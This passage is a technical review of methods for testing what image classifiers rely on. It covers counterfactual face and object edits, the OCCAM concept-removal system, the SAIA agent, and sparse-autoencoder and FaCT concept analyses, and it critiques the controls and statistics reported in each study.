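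Inspection can rule out most of the edited images. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five people checked pairs of faces in which an editor had changed the visible signs of sex. Only 230 of 720 pairs from one dataset and 144 of 632 from another passed. Five other people then judged that the intended change had succeeded in at least 96% of the pairs that passed, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in about 94% or more. However, the editor tended to remove makeup from women's faces, which the rules allowed. These pairs therefore cannot separate the effect of facial features from that of makeup, which had changed the output of Kirchler and colleagues' smile classifier.

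Newer image editors still make such mistakes. *RAGE* (2026) reports that an existing method, instructed to turn the clods of earth beneath a black bird into eggs, also changed the bird's species. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-Edit altered a fox that it had not been instructed to change.

Automatic checks catch some of these errors. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) outlines the target object and measures how much the pixels outside the outline changed. This check would detect the fox, but not a dog whose breed changes along with its fur, because both changes lie inside the outline.

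Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, check whether an edit changed the intended feature. They planted a bias in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, so that it relied on jets of water, and then searched thousands of features for the ones the classifier used. For the water jet, a simplified copy of the classifier predicted 444 label changes. The real classifier's label changed in 109 of these cases, and in 92 of those a second measurement confirmed that the jet feature had moved in the intended direction. The water jet ranked first, while a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" dropped from 309 predicted changes to 4 confirmed ones. But the check doesn't establish that everything else stayed the same. In a related test on railway cars, edits to a "tracks" feature often recomposed the whole scene.

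Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that some edits will change more than the intended attribute, and they try to correct for this. They had people rate the skin tone, hair, age, makeup and other attributes of each generated face, then estimated the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant. This matters because their generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may have hidden an effect of hair length on errors. The correction works only for attributes that people have rated. The researchers noticed only after collecting the ratings that changing dark-skinned men into women often added earrings, which the classifiers may have relied on.

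If a classifier's output changes steadily across a series of edits, the classifier depends on something that changes along the series. The property the edits were meant to change is the likely cause only if inspection, measurements or a comparison with an unbiased network make it unlikely that other changes in the images explain the result.

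## Removing named objects automatically across thousands of images

Inspecting edits by eye is practical for dozens of photographs but not for thousands. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically chooses what to remove from a photograph, removes it and records the change in the prediction. The system uses only the scores the classifier returns, so it works even on commercial classifiers whose internals are secret.

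### Four removals from a photograph of a macaw

OCCAM combines three existing AI models with the classifier under test. For each photograph, the steps are:

1. Gemma 3, a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images), lists the concepts it recognises. It can use any words, not just those on a fixed list.
2. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. OCCAM drops any concept that SAM 3 cannot find.
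3. LaMa, an inpainting program, removes one concept from the original photograph and fills the gap. It does this separately for each concept.
4. The classifier scores every edited photograph.

OCCAM then stores the effect of each concept k:

effect of k = p(x) − p(x without k)

Here x is the photograph and p is the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the original. In one example, Gemma 3 listed four concepts for a photograph of a macaw, a kind of parrot.

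| Removed | Probability of "macaw" | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45% | |
| eye | 56% | −11 |
| beak | 45% | 0 |
| feathers | 14% | 31 |
| macaw | 0.02% | 45 |

Removing the eye made the classifier more confident. The eye may have been evidence against "macaw", or LaMa's fill may have looked like more plumage. Removing the beak had no effect, but this may be another case where the rest of the image provided the same evidence.

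Removing a named concept can reveal duplicated evidence that the black squares of an occlusion map miss, such as the two patches of stripes in the toy zebra classifier. If SAM 3 marked both patches as "stripes", OCCAM would remove them together and the zebra logit would fall by 4. But OCCAM would still miss duplicated evidence with different names, such as a beak and a tail. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint removal changes the label. They erase the concepts from a network's activations instead of the image. One such set for photographs of ships contained "bay" and "countryside". Ten concepts form 1,023 possible sets, so testing them all by inpainting would be slow.

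### A graph of measured effects

OCCAM stores its results as a graph, a network of linked records. Each class, image, concept and removal has its own record, and a removal's record holds the effect, the mask (the marked pixels) and the edited photograph. To relate "macaw" to "feathers", which have no direct link in the graph, an analyst runs a query that collects all the photographs the classifier labelled "macaw", groups the removals by concept, and returns the number of photographs and the average drop for each concept. A language model can then turn the answer into a written report.

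Analysts can compare classes in the same way. ConceptExplainer links "ambulance" and "police van" if their windows produce similar activations, regardless of how the windows affect the predictions. A query to OCCAM's graph might show that removing windows lowers the probability of "ambulance" by 3 percentage points on average and that of "police van" by 20. The classes would then share a visible feature, but predictions of "police van" would depend on it more.

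The averages cover only the photographs in which Gemma 3 mentioned windows and SAM 3 found them. Gemma 3 may be more likely to mention windows when they are prominent, which would make the average effect too large. It may also use several names for one thing, such as "feathers" and "plumage", which would split the evidence between them. Russo and colleagues ran a program that checks the graph for logical consistency, for example that each removal belongs to an image and a concept. The program catches errors in how the records are organized, but not incorrect estimates of the effects.

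Each stored effect also concerns only the class the classifier originally predicted, so it does not show whether a concept helps the classifier choose between two classes. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) instead measures how much the difference between two classes' logits changes. It tests its rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts and subtracting the effect of removing two from a random ranking. It edits activations, as Canizales and colleagues do.

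### Confidence drops on 15,380 photographs

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a 2025 method that locates concepts using a network's internal activations. They used the same procedure to remove the regions each method found, on 15,380 photographs for each of three networks. The photographs came from Broden, a collection with labels for objects, parts, materials and colours.

They expressed each drop as a percentage of the original probability. In the macaw photograph, the four drops are 0%, 0%, 69% and almost 100%, so the average is 42% and the largest is almost 100%. The last column of the table gives the largest change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This change keeps growing as a probability approaches zero.

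| Network | Method | Average drop | Largest drop | Largest change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CE-FAM | 44.2% | 84.1% | 3.37 |
| ResNet-50 | OCCAM | 47.2% | 93.9% | 4.57 |
| ResNet-18 | CE-FAM | 49.1% | 87.8% | 4.80 |
| ResNet-18 | OCCAM | 51.8% | 95.9% | 6.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | CE-FAM | 46.2% | 87.0% | 5.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | OCCAM | 49.7% | 96.2% | 6.76 |

OCCAM's average drop was about 3 points larger than CE-FAM's on each network, and its maximum drop was 8 to 10 points larger. It also found usable concepts in 99.6% of photographs, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

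These percentages are hard to interpret because a removal that raises the probability, as removing the macaw's eye did, counts as a drop of zero. Suppose meaningless edits change a probability of 50% to 40% half of the time and to 60% the other half. The average change is zero, but the average drop is 10%. The largest drop is also hard to interpret, because a method that tries more concepts has more chances of finding a large one. Neither score includes a control, such as removing a random region of the same size.

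A separate test checked whether the masks cover the right part of the image. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines drawn around the objects, OCCAM found the right region more often than CE-FAM for ResNet-18 (68% against 53%), but less often for ResNet-50 (68% against 74%) and ViT-B/16 (66% against 78%). The researchers weighted each mask with a Grad-CAM heat map to make the methods comparable, so these figures do not measure the masks alone.

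### Why a low FID is weak evidence

LaMa's fill could lower a prediction even if the removed object did not matter. To rule this out, Russo and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the original and edited photographs. FID compares the activations that two sets of images produce in an Inception network. For a single activation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each set, it is

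FID = (μ1 − μ2)² + (σ1 − σ2)²

The full version uses many activations and accounts for how they vary together. Identical sets have an FID of 0. The edited photographs scored 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S. Russo and colleagues conclude from these scores that the drops reflect "genuine causal effects" of removing the concepts.

The edits caused the drops, since the classifier gave different outputs for the two versions of each photograph. But a low FID does not establish that the missing concept caused them. FID compares whole sets of images, so large changes to individual images can cancel out. Suppose an activation is 0 for half of the photographs and 2 for the rest, and the edits turn every 0 into 2 and every 2 into 0. The mean and standard deviation are both still 1, so the FID is 0.

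A low FID doesn't show that the objects are gone. If LaMa had left every photograph untouched, the FID would have been 0, the best possible score. Small edits also keep the score low, so any that remove only an eye or a beak may hide problems with the few that remove a whole bird. The Inception network used to compute FID also may not respond to a flaw that strongly affects ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16.

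Two papers describe inpainting flaws that could affect these tests. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) tries to correct two known faults in removal programs, which sometimes invent new objects and sometimes produce a fill shaped like the mask. A macaw-shaped patch of leaves would still contain the bird's outline. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studies programs that pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, which leaves faint traces even outside the mask. Detectors recognised nearly all of these images when the mask covered less than 5% of the picture. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask, accuracy fell by 44 points, to chance. LaMa works differently and may not leave such traces, but the result shows that networks can respond to changes outside the mask.

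A better check would look at each pair of photographs. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) calculate an effect the same way as OCCAM, but with logits. They discard a pair if the removal failed, changed other content substantially or left conspicuous flaws. They avoid inpainting for their two main datasets because those images are composites, which they can rebuild with a different background and exactly the same bird or car. They also discard pairs with a small effect. This suits their aim of following an effect through the network, but it would exaggerate the average in a study like OCCAM's.

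A test of object removal must also check that everything else is preserved. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) reports that, in a captioning model, one way of altering the internal representation removed the object from 86.0% of captions but preserved only 14.1% of the rest of the caption.

Control removals would address the remaining doubt. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removed the ten most influential concepts for each of 5,000 images and changed 16.9% of CLIP's predictions, compared with 1.4% when it removed ten random concepts. This control is lenient because random concepts may hardly be present in an image. A stricter control for OCCAM would be to inpaint an area of the same size elsewhere in the same photograph.

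### Large masks and whole objects

A large mask removes more evidence than a small one, and LaMa must fill a larger area with generated content. Russo and colleagues excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the photograph, so one that covered 90% would have stayed in. The table of confidence drops is not adjusted for mask size. OCCAM stores the area of every mask, so an analyst could limit the comparison to concepts of similar size without running the classifier again.

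Dividing each effect by the mask's area would create the opposite problem. If the macaw covered 40% of the photograph, its 45-point effect would become about 1.1 points per percent of area. An eye that covered 0.5% and changed the probability by one point by chance would score 2.

The macaw example also shows why the names matter. According to the written report for this class, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and little on the beak and eye. But the first four all name the same bird, and removing it also removes its beak and eye. The resulting drop therefore doesn't show whether the classifier recognises macaws by their colours or their beaks.

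Removing the whole object is still useful for finding classifiers that rely on the background. The classifier that used snow to identify wolves would probably still label a photograph "wolf" after OCCAM removed the animal, and a query could find such cases among thousands of photographs. To learn which features of a macaw matter, an analyst would need smaller edits, such as recolouring the feathers without changing the outline, or removing equal areas of wing, tail and beak.

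### Removing up to three concepts from CLIP and SigLIP

Russo and colleagues also tested four versions of CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP, which classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. For each network, they ranked the concepts by average effect, adjusted for mask size, and took the top three. They first removed only the third-ranked concept, then the second and third, and finally all three.

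| Network | Accuracy, nothing removed | One concept removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69% | 23% | 11% | 7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64% | 22% | 11% | 8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76% | 26% | 13% | 8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 77% | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| SigLIP | 78% | 29% | 17% | 14% |

The concept ranked least influential had by far the largest effect. For CLIP ViT-B/16, removing it lowered accuracy by 46 points, while removing the most influential one last lowered it by only 4. The ranking could still be right, because little accuracy was left to lose by then. The adjustment for size may also have given a low rank to a concept with a large mask. Removing each concept alone would help settle whether the ranking is right.

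SigLIP kept 18% of its original accuracy after its top three objects were removed, and the CLIP networks kept 10% to 13%. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP relies on more of the image. But each network had its own top three objects, so SigLIP's masks may have been smaller.

The concepts for "volleyball" included hair for all the networks, smiling faces for CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, and "youth" for SigLIP. Youth is hard to remove from a photograph with a mask. SAM 3 presumably marked a young person, in which case LaMa removed the player and the drop does not show whether SigLIP relied on age. Testing that would require a picture of the same player looking older.

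### Ratings of the written reports

To evaluate the graph, Russo and colleagues had a language model write reports on five ImageNet-S classes from the same measurements in three formats, which were plain text, a structured data file, and the graph with its queries. Four other language models and 30 people rated from 1 to 5 how well each report fitted a set of images. The people's average scores were 4.55 for plain text, 4.33 for the data file and 4.70 for the graph. Across all five groups of judges, the averages were 4.31, 4.23 and 4.78, respectively.

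All four language models rated the graph higher, but the differences are small. With five reports per format, a difference of 0.2 in one model's average rating could come from one point on one report. The ratings also don't test whether the reports describe the classifier correctly. A report that mentions plumage will fit photographs of macaws even if the classifier ignores plumage. Asking the judges to predict how the classifier will respond to new edits would be a better test.

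### An agent that revises its hypothesis

OCCAM applies the same operation to every photograph and can test only what a mask can cover. It cannot ask whether a classifier prefers red buses to blue ones. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, called SAIA, can choose its own experiments. It uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write short programs that score images, retrieve the photographs with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. It works as follows:

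1. SAIA looks at images with high scores and proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on.
2. It generates or edits images to test these attributes, and settles on one description.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. Both groups contain the target object.
4. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the averages of the two groups are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again.

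In the researchers' poster on the same work, SAIA investigates a detector of suits. It first concludes that the detector relies on corporate settings, but some office images score low and others score high. It then compares men and women in suits and concludes that the detector scores men higher. In the next check, images that should score high receive 0.65 to 0.75, and those that should score low receive 0.17 to 0.27.

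SAIA runs for at most ten rounds and usually needs two to four. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

### 130 detectors with known preferences

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial detectors with built-in preferences, such as for red buses, ceramic vases or birds on beaches. Each consists of an ordinary object detector and a second network that checks for the preferred attribute. If the object is missing, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1. If both the object and the attribute are present, the score is d, the object detector's own score. If only the object is present, the score is

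(1 − α) · d

The constant α sets the strength of the preference. For a bird with d = 0.8, the score away from a beach is 0.4 when α is 0.5 and 0.08 when α is 0.9.

SAIA's descriptions got better on average at predicting high and low scores with each round, and they predicted scores better than descriptions from three simpler methods. One method described the highest-scoring images without any experiments, another ran experiments without the final check, and the third took the best result from ten such runs. With α at 0.9, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a competing method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference. A trained network may also be harder to investigate than these detectors, because it can depend on many attributes to different degrees.

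SAIA had most trouble with detectors that responded to either of two attributes. It found both attributes in four of five detectors that required the two together, but in only one of five that required just one. For a detector that responded more strongly to benches that were wooden or on a beach, for example, it described traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. The researchers suggest that SAIA stops after finding one attribute, but it found neither in three of the five cases, so stopping early can explain at most one of its four failures. Duplicated evidence also causes difficulty more generally, as in the toy zebra classifier.

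SAIA also did worse when a detector's bias ran against stereotypes, such as scoring aprons higher on men. The researchers think the language model's biases may limit which hypotheses it generates. The image generator is biased too. It almost always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie, which makes it hard to discover that a tie detector favors men. When the researchers varied this bias, SAIA still found the detector's bias every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the generated people were men. In another test, they replaced half of the prompts with empty text, and SAIA detected the problem and adapted in 80% of the affected trials.

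The researchers then applied SAIA to CLIP and to YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in street scenes. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on laboratories to recognise scientists, and YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. To check this, the researchers selected real photographs with and without these attributes.

| Network and concept | Generated images, with / without attribute | Real photographs, with / without attribute |
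|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference had the same direction in all five cases, but its size was not consistent. It shrank from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and doubled from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians. The comparison of real photographs also didn't change anything in them. People at a crosswalk may be larger in the frame or easier to see than people elsewhere, and either could raise the score. Painting out the crosswalk in the same photographs would be a more direct test.

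Automatically removing a named concept from many photographs provides evidence that these edits lower the classifier's confidence in its predictions. Researchers can attribute the drop to the concept itself only if removing other regions of the same size has less effect and checks of individual images confirm that the edits removed the concept and little else.

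## Testing shared concepts inside the network

A more direct way to test whether GoogLeNet uses the same internal stripe feature for zebras and lionfish is to switch off that feature, without altering the photographs, and measure the logits of both classes. If this lowers both logits, and switching off an unrelated feature does not, the later layers probably use the stripe feature for both classes. A link in ConceptExplainer cannot show this, and neither can repainting the animals in the photographs.

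### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An analyst first needs a feature to switch off. A single neuron is usually a poor choice because many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns. Networks may represent more properties than they have neurons by encoding each property as a direction, which is a particular pattern of activations across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to recover these directions.

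Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in a photograph. The autoencoder rewrites each list of 768 activations in terms of 8,192 features. A typical sparse autoencoder works as follows, where x is the list of activations at one position:

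1. The encoder computes the strength of each feature: z_k = max(0, w_k · x + c_k).
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength: reconstruction = b + z_1 · d_1 + z_2 · d_2 + … + z_m · d_m.
3. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to make |x − reconstruction|² + λ · (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m) as small as possible.

Here w_k is the pattern that feature k detects, and d_k is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The first part of the training formula rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Another version, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

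The autoencoder learns from photographs of all the classes without their labels, so a feature can belong to one class or to many. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one feature that is active mainly for gull-like birds and another that captures heads and throats across classes.

### Switching a feature off or amplifying it

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with the values (5.2, 3.9). The autoencoder represents them as 5 units of a stripe feature, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), and 2 units of a fur feature, whose direction is (1, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4), which is close to the original.

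An analyst can switch off the stripes feature by setting its strength to zero and passing the new reconstruction, (2, 0), to the later layers. This also replaces the original activations with an imperfect copy, so Sharma compared the result with a baseline in which the network received the reconstruction with every feature left on.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid the problem by changing only the chosen feature's contribution:

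edited activations = x + (γ − 1) · z_k · d_k

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 turns the feature off, and γ = 2 doubles its strength. In the example, turning off the stripes gives (2.2, −0.1) and doubling them gives (8.2, 7.9). Some layers never produce negative values, so even a correct subtraction can create negative activations that the later layers have never received.

### A design for zebras and lionfish

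The following test is an illustration with invented numbers. The analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GoogLeNet and looks for a feature that is strongly active on zebras and lionfish but weakly active on animals without stripes. The analyst then runs the network on new photographs with this feature switched off at every position and records the zebra and lionfish logits.

The analyst then does the same with a control feature that has nothing to do with stripes, such as one for blurred backgrounds. The control feature should contribute about as much to the activations in the same photographs, because any large enough change may disturb the later layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. It pairs each feature with another that is active on the same prompt and has a decoder direction within 5% of the same length. Matching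 the whole contribution (strength times direction) would be stricter.

| Fall in zebra logit (zebra photographs) | Fall in lionfish logit (lionfish photographs) | Fall in either logit with the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Both classes depend on the feature |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only the zebra class depends on it |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Any change of this size lowers the logits |
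| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Neither class depends on it, or other features duplicate it |

As a further check, the analyst could record both logits for every photograph. If the feature supports both classes, switching it off in a zebra photograph should usually also lower the lionfish logit. To investigate duplicates, the analyst could switch off several stripe features together, or amplify the feature in photographs of plain fish and see whether the lionfish logit rises.

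### A tower feature in churches and petrol pumps

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the logits in a ResNet-18. One feature was often active for both churches and petrol pumps shaped like towers. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Enhancing it had the opposite effect on petrol pumps and chain saws. Flovik suggests that the network has other evidence for churches, such as steeples and stained glass, and that it has learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws.

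However, Flovik edited the classifier's weights instead of its activations. For each activation j, the suppressed weight was

new weight = old weight · max(0, 1 − α · |c_j|)

where c_j is the feature's value for that activation and α is the strength of the edit. This weakens every activation that the feature involves, even in photographs where the feature is inactive, and so weakens any other feature that uses the same activations. The chain saw result might therefore have nothing to do with towers. Subtracting the feature's own contribution would be a cleaner test. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the church logit could have fallen without changing many labels.

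### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Analysts usually name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. In a vision transformer this can be misleading, because self-attention mixes information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

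The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, using 500 million image patches. Their method, CaFE, then uses attribution to estimate how much each patch of an input image contributed to a feature's activation.

They checked the estimates with insertion tests, measuring the feature's activation instead of a class score. In layers throughout the network, the patches CaFE chose restored the activation faster than the patches where the feature had been most active. The improvement was modest for features that were active in the same place as their cause. Of the four attribution methods they tried, AttnLRP, which is designed for transformers, worked best. These insertion tests measure whether the chosen patches are enough to activate the feature, but they use mostly blank images, which the network may handle strangely.

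The researchers also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. This count depends on human judgement. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), Kim, Han and Kwak describe another layer 22 example, a feature for "three". The patches where it was most active seemed arbitrary, but the evidence came from three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

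In a transformer, a stripe feature might be most active on the grass beside a zebra. Switching the feature off only on the animal would then miss much of its effect, and an analyst who looked at the active patches might mistake it for a grass feature. Convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet have less of this problem, because each position in the early layers receives information only from its surroundings.

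### Aircraft parts in ConvNeXt

Sharma compared editing the image with editing the features. He chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts of biplanes. For each feature, he took the 50 patches where it was most active. He tested blurring the patch, alone or with its neighbours, and switching off the feature, at that position or at all 49 positions. As controls, he blurred random patches and switched off random features.

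| Edit | Fall in logit of correct class | Fall with control | Labels changed | Labels changed with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 by 3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Switch off feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Switch off feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the larger block lowered the logit about 46 times as much as switching off the feature everywhere. Sharma concludes that the features help locate important parts of the image, but that the network's evidence is spread over many features. Blurring a block disturbs all the features there at once, so its large effect is not evidence that the named feature matters. The small effect of switching off a feature at one position is unsurprising, because the network averages the 49 positions before it computes the logits.

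The control for the features is weak because most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive in any given patch, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. The difference between 0.098 and 0.000 therefore shows that the chosen features have some effect, but not that they have a larger effect than other active features. This is why the design for zebras and lionfish needs a control of matched strength.

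The eight features were also poor candidates for a test of sharing. For three of them, the 50 most active patches all came from a single aircraft family, such as the Boeing 747. The feature for airliner windows was more widely shared, although 78% of its top patches came from the Boeing 737. Sharma reports the logit of the correct class and its margin over the highest logit among the other classes, but a test of sharing would need the logits of at least two airliners with the same windows.

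### From active patches to reliable names

A feature called "stripes" may represent high contrast or a black and white coat instead. To test what a feature represents, Gu and colleagues change its strength in the activations of an image encoder, a network that turns an image into activations but does not assign labels. A second network then generates an image from the edited activations. One feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, judging by the photographs that activated it most, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or the fact that the bird was flying. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter in the generated image, which suggested that it represented colour.

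To measure whether the edited pictures help, the researchers asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can view images, which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. They tested 1,000 features for each of two encoders on four datasets. On one set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when shown only the photographs that activated the feature most. Adding photographs that activated it little raised accuracy to 73.0%, and then adding the edited pictures raised it to 74.8%. The edited pictures improved accuracy in seven of the eight encoder-dataset combinations and lowered it slightly in the other. The photographs that activated the feature little therefore helped more than the edited pictures did, and they are much easier to obtain.

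The generated pictures can also be wrong. The researchers checked whether steering a feature had moved it in the intended direction. It had for only 64.4% of the features of individual patches, and for 87.0% of the features of the whole image, which they edited by combining many patch features. As with inpainting, the test also relies on a second model, the image generator, whose inner workings are hard to interpret.

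In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) measured how well words can describe features. A program captions each patch of an image. A language model uses the captions and the feature's strength on each patch to guess which concept the feature represents. It then predicts the feature's strength on other images from their captions. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

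The researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. The reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average interpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without producing features that people understand. Other measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score, and mostly did not correlate with each other.

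These low scores may partly reflect the captions, which leave out visual detail. The plain autoencoders also kept about half of their features active, so they were hardly sparse. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

Another approach is to choose the concepts before training the features. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains some features to represent concepts the user specifies, using labels and outlines from other AI models, and leaves the rest unassigned. An analyst could request a stripe feature this way, but would still have to test whether the classifier uses it.

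### FaCT: concepts that add up to the logit

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build shared concepts into the classifier itself. They start with a B-cos network, whose layers have no constant terms. Each unit has a list of weights w of length 1 and computes

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) measures how closely the input x matches the direction of w, and B is a setting greater than 1. For any particular image, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum, although the weights differ from image to image. The researchers then insert a sparse autoencoder and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers. Every logit is therefore an exact sum:

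logit of a class = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + contribution of concept K

In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. All classes use the same set of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, so an analyst can compare a concept's contributions to two logits without clustering.

The researchers did this for a basketball photograph that FaCT labelled "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys, limbs and people in sports shirts contributed to both logits, while other concepts contributed to only one. The researchers attribute the confusion to the shared concepts. But as with the windows that all seven vehicle classes share, the choice between two classes depends on the difference between a concept's contributions to their logits.

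A concept's exact contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. For example, a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has an output of 3 · 0.6 = 1.8, all of which comes from the first input. Although the second input contributes nothing, setting it to zero raises the output by 1.2, to 3, because the input vector then points in the same direction as the weights.

The researchers deleted concepts in order of their contributions. Across 50 classes, this lowered logits and accuracy faster than ordering the concepts by either of two established measures of importance. In early layers, part of the sharp drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, perhaps because they represent an average image. The researchers' ranking still worked best when they left those concepts in place.

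### FaCT's consistency, ratings and accuracy

To check whether a concept picks out similar things in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score. For each image, they take the features that DINOv2, a separate image encoder, computes for each pixel, and average them with more weight on the pixels that activate the concept. A concept's consistency is the average cosine similarity between these results across pairs of images, with more weight on images where the concept is strong. Then

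C²-score = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a concept with random locations

Without the subtraction, concepts that belong to one class would have an unfair advantage, because images of the same class already resemble each other. Random locations had a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within single classes. In a ResNet-50, the B-cos network's own channels scored 0.09 and FaCT's concepts scored 0.37. The score depends on DINOv2's features, so it may undervalue patterns that those features don't capture.

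In a user study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the original channels. Showing which pixels activated a concept raised the ratings of hard-to-interpret concepts in early layers by about half a point out of five. The C²-score correlated positively with every participant's ratings, with a correlation above 0.7 for 20 of them. The ratings measure whether people found a meaning in the images, but that meaning may be wrong.

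Adding the autoencoder lowered the B-cos network's ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% and took less than 0.2 milliseconds more per image.

### A graph of concepts between layers

Kim, Han and Kwak trace concepts through an ordinary ResNet-50. Their graph connects a concept in one layer to the concepts it influences in a later layer. They estimate the strength of each connection by applying Integrated Gradients, as described for deletion curves, to concepts instead of pixels.

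One photograph of a house finch, a small bird with red plumage, was mostly grey, but a "red" concept in an early layer still had a large role in the graph. It fed into "bird chest" in a later layer and then into the class "house finch". Other concepts, such as "round head" and "bird torso", also contributed to similar classes, which could explain why the network treats these birds as similar.

The researchers tested the connections by deleting or inserting early concepts in order of estimated importance, over 100 images, and measuring how closely the later activations matched a target concept. Integrated Gradients found the influential concepts better than the alternatives did. However, the researchers did not measure the effect on the logits. To test the house finch example, an analyst would have to delete "red" in many photographs and compare the fall in the house finch logit with the falls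 for similar birds without red plumage.

FaCT's contributions add up exactly because its network was designed that way. The graph's connections are estimates, but they describe a network that already exists.

### Reconstruction errors and features that vary with training

Tests inside an existing network depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activations. Kim, Han and Kwak measured this by dividing the size of the reconstruction error by the size of the original activations. For sparse autoencoders on ResNet-50, the result ranged from 0.48 in a late layer to 1.90 in an early one. Reconstructing every activation as zero would score 1, so some of the autoencoders did worse than that. The researchers therefore built their graph with k-means clustering, which scored between 0.37 and 0.69 but still leaves out much of what the network computes.

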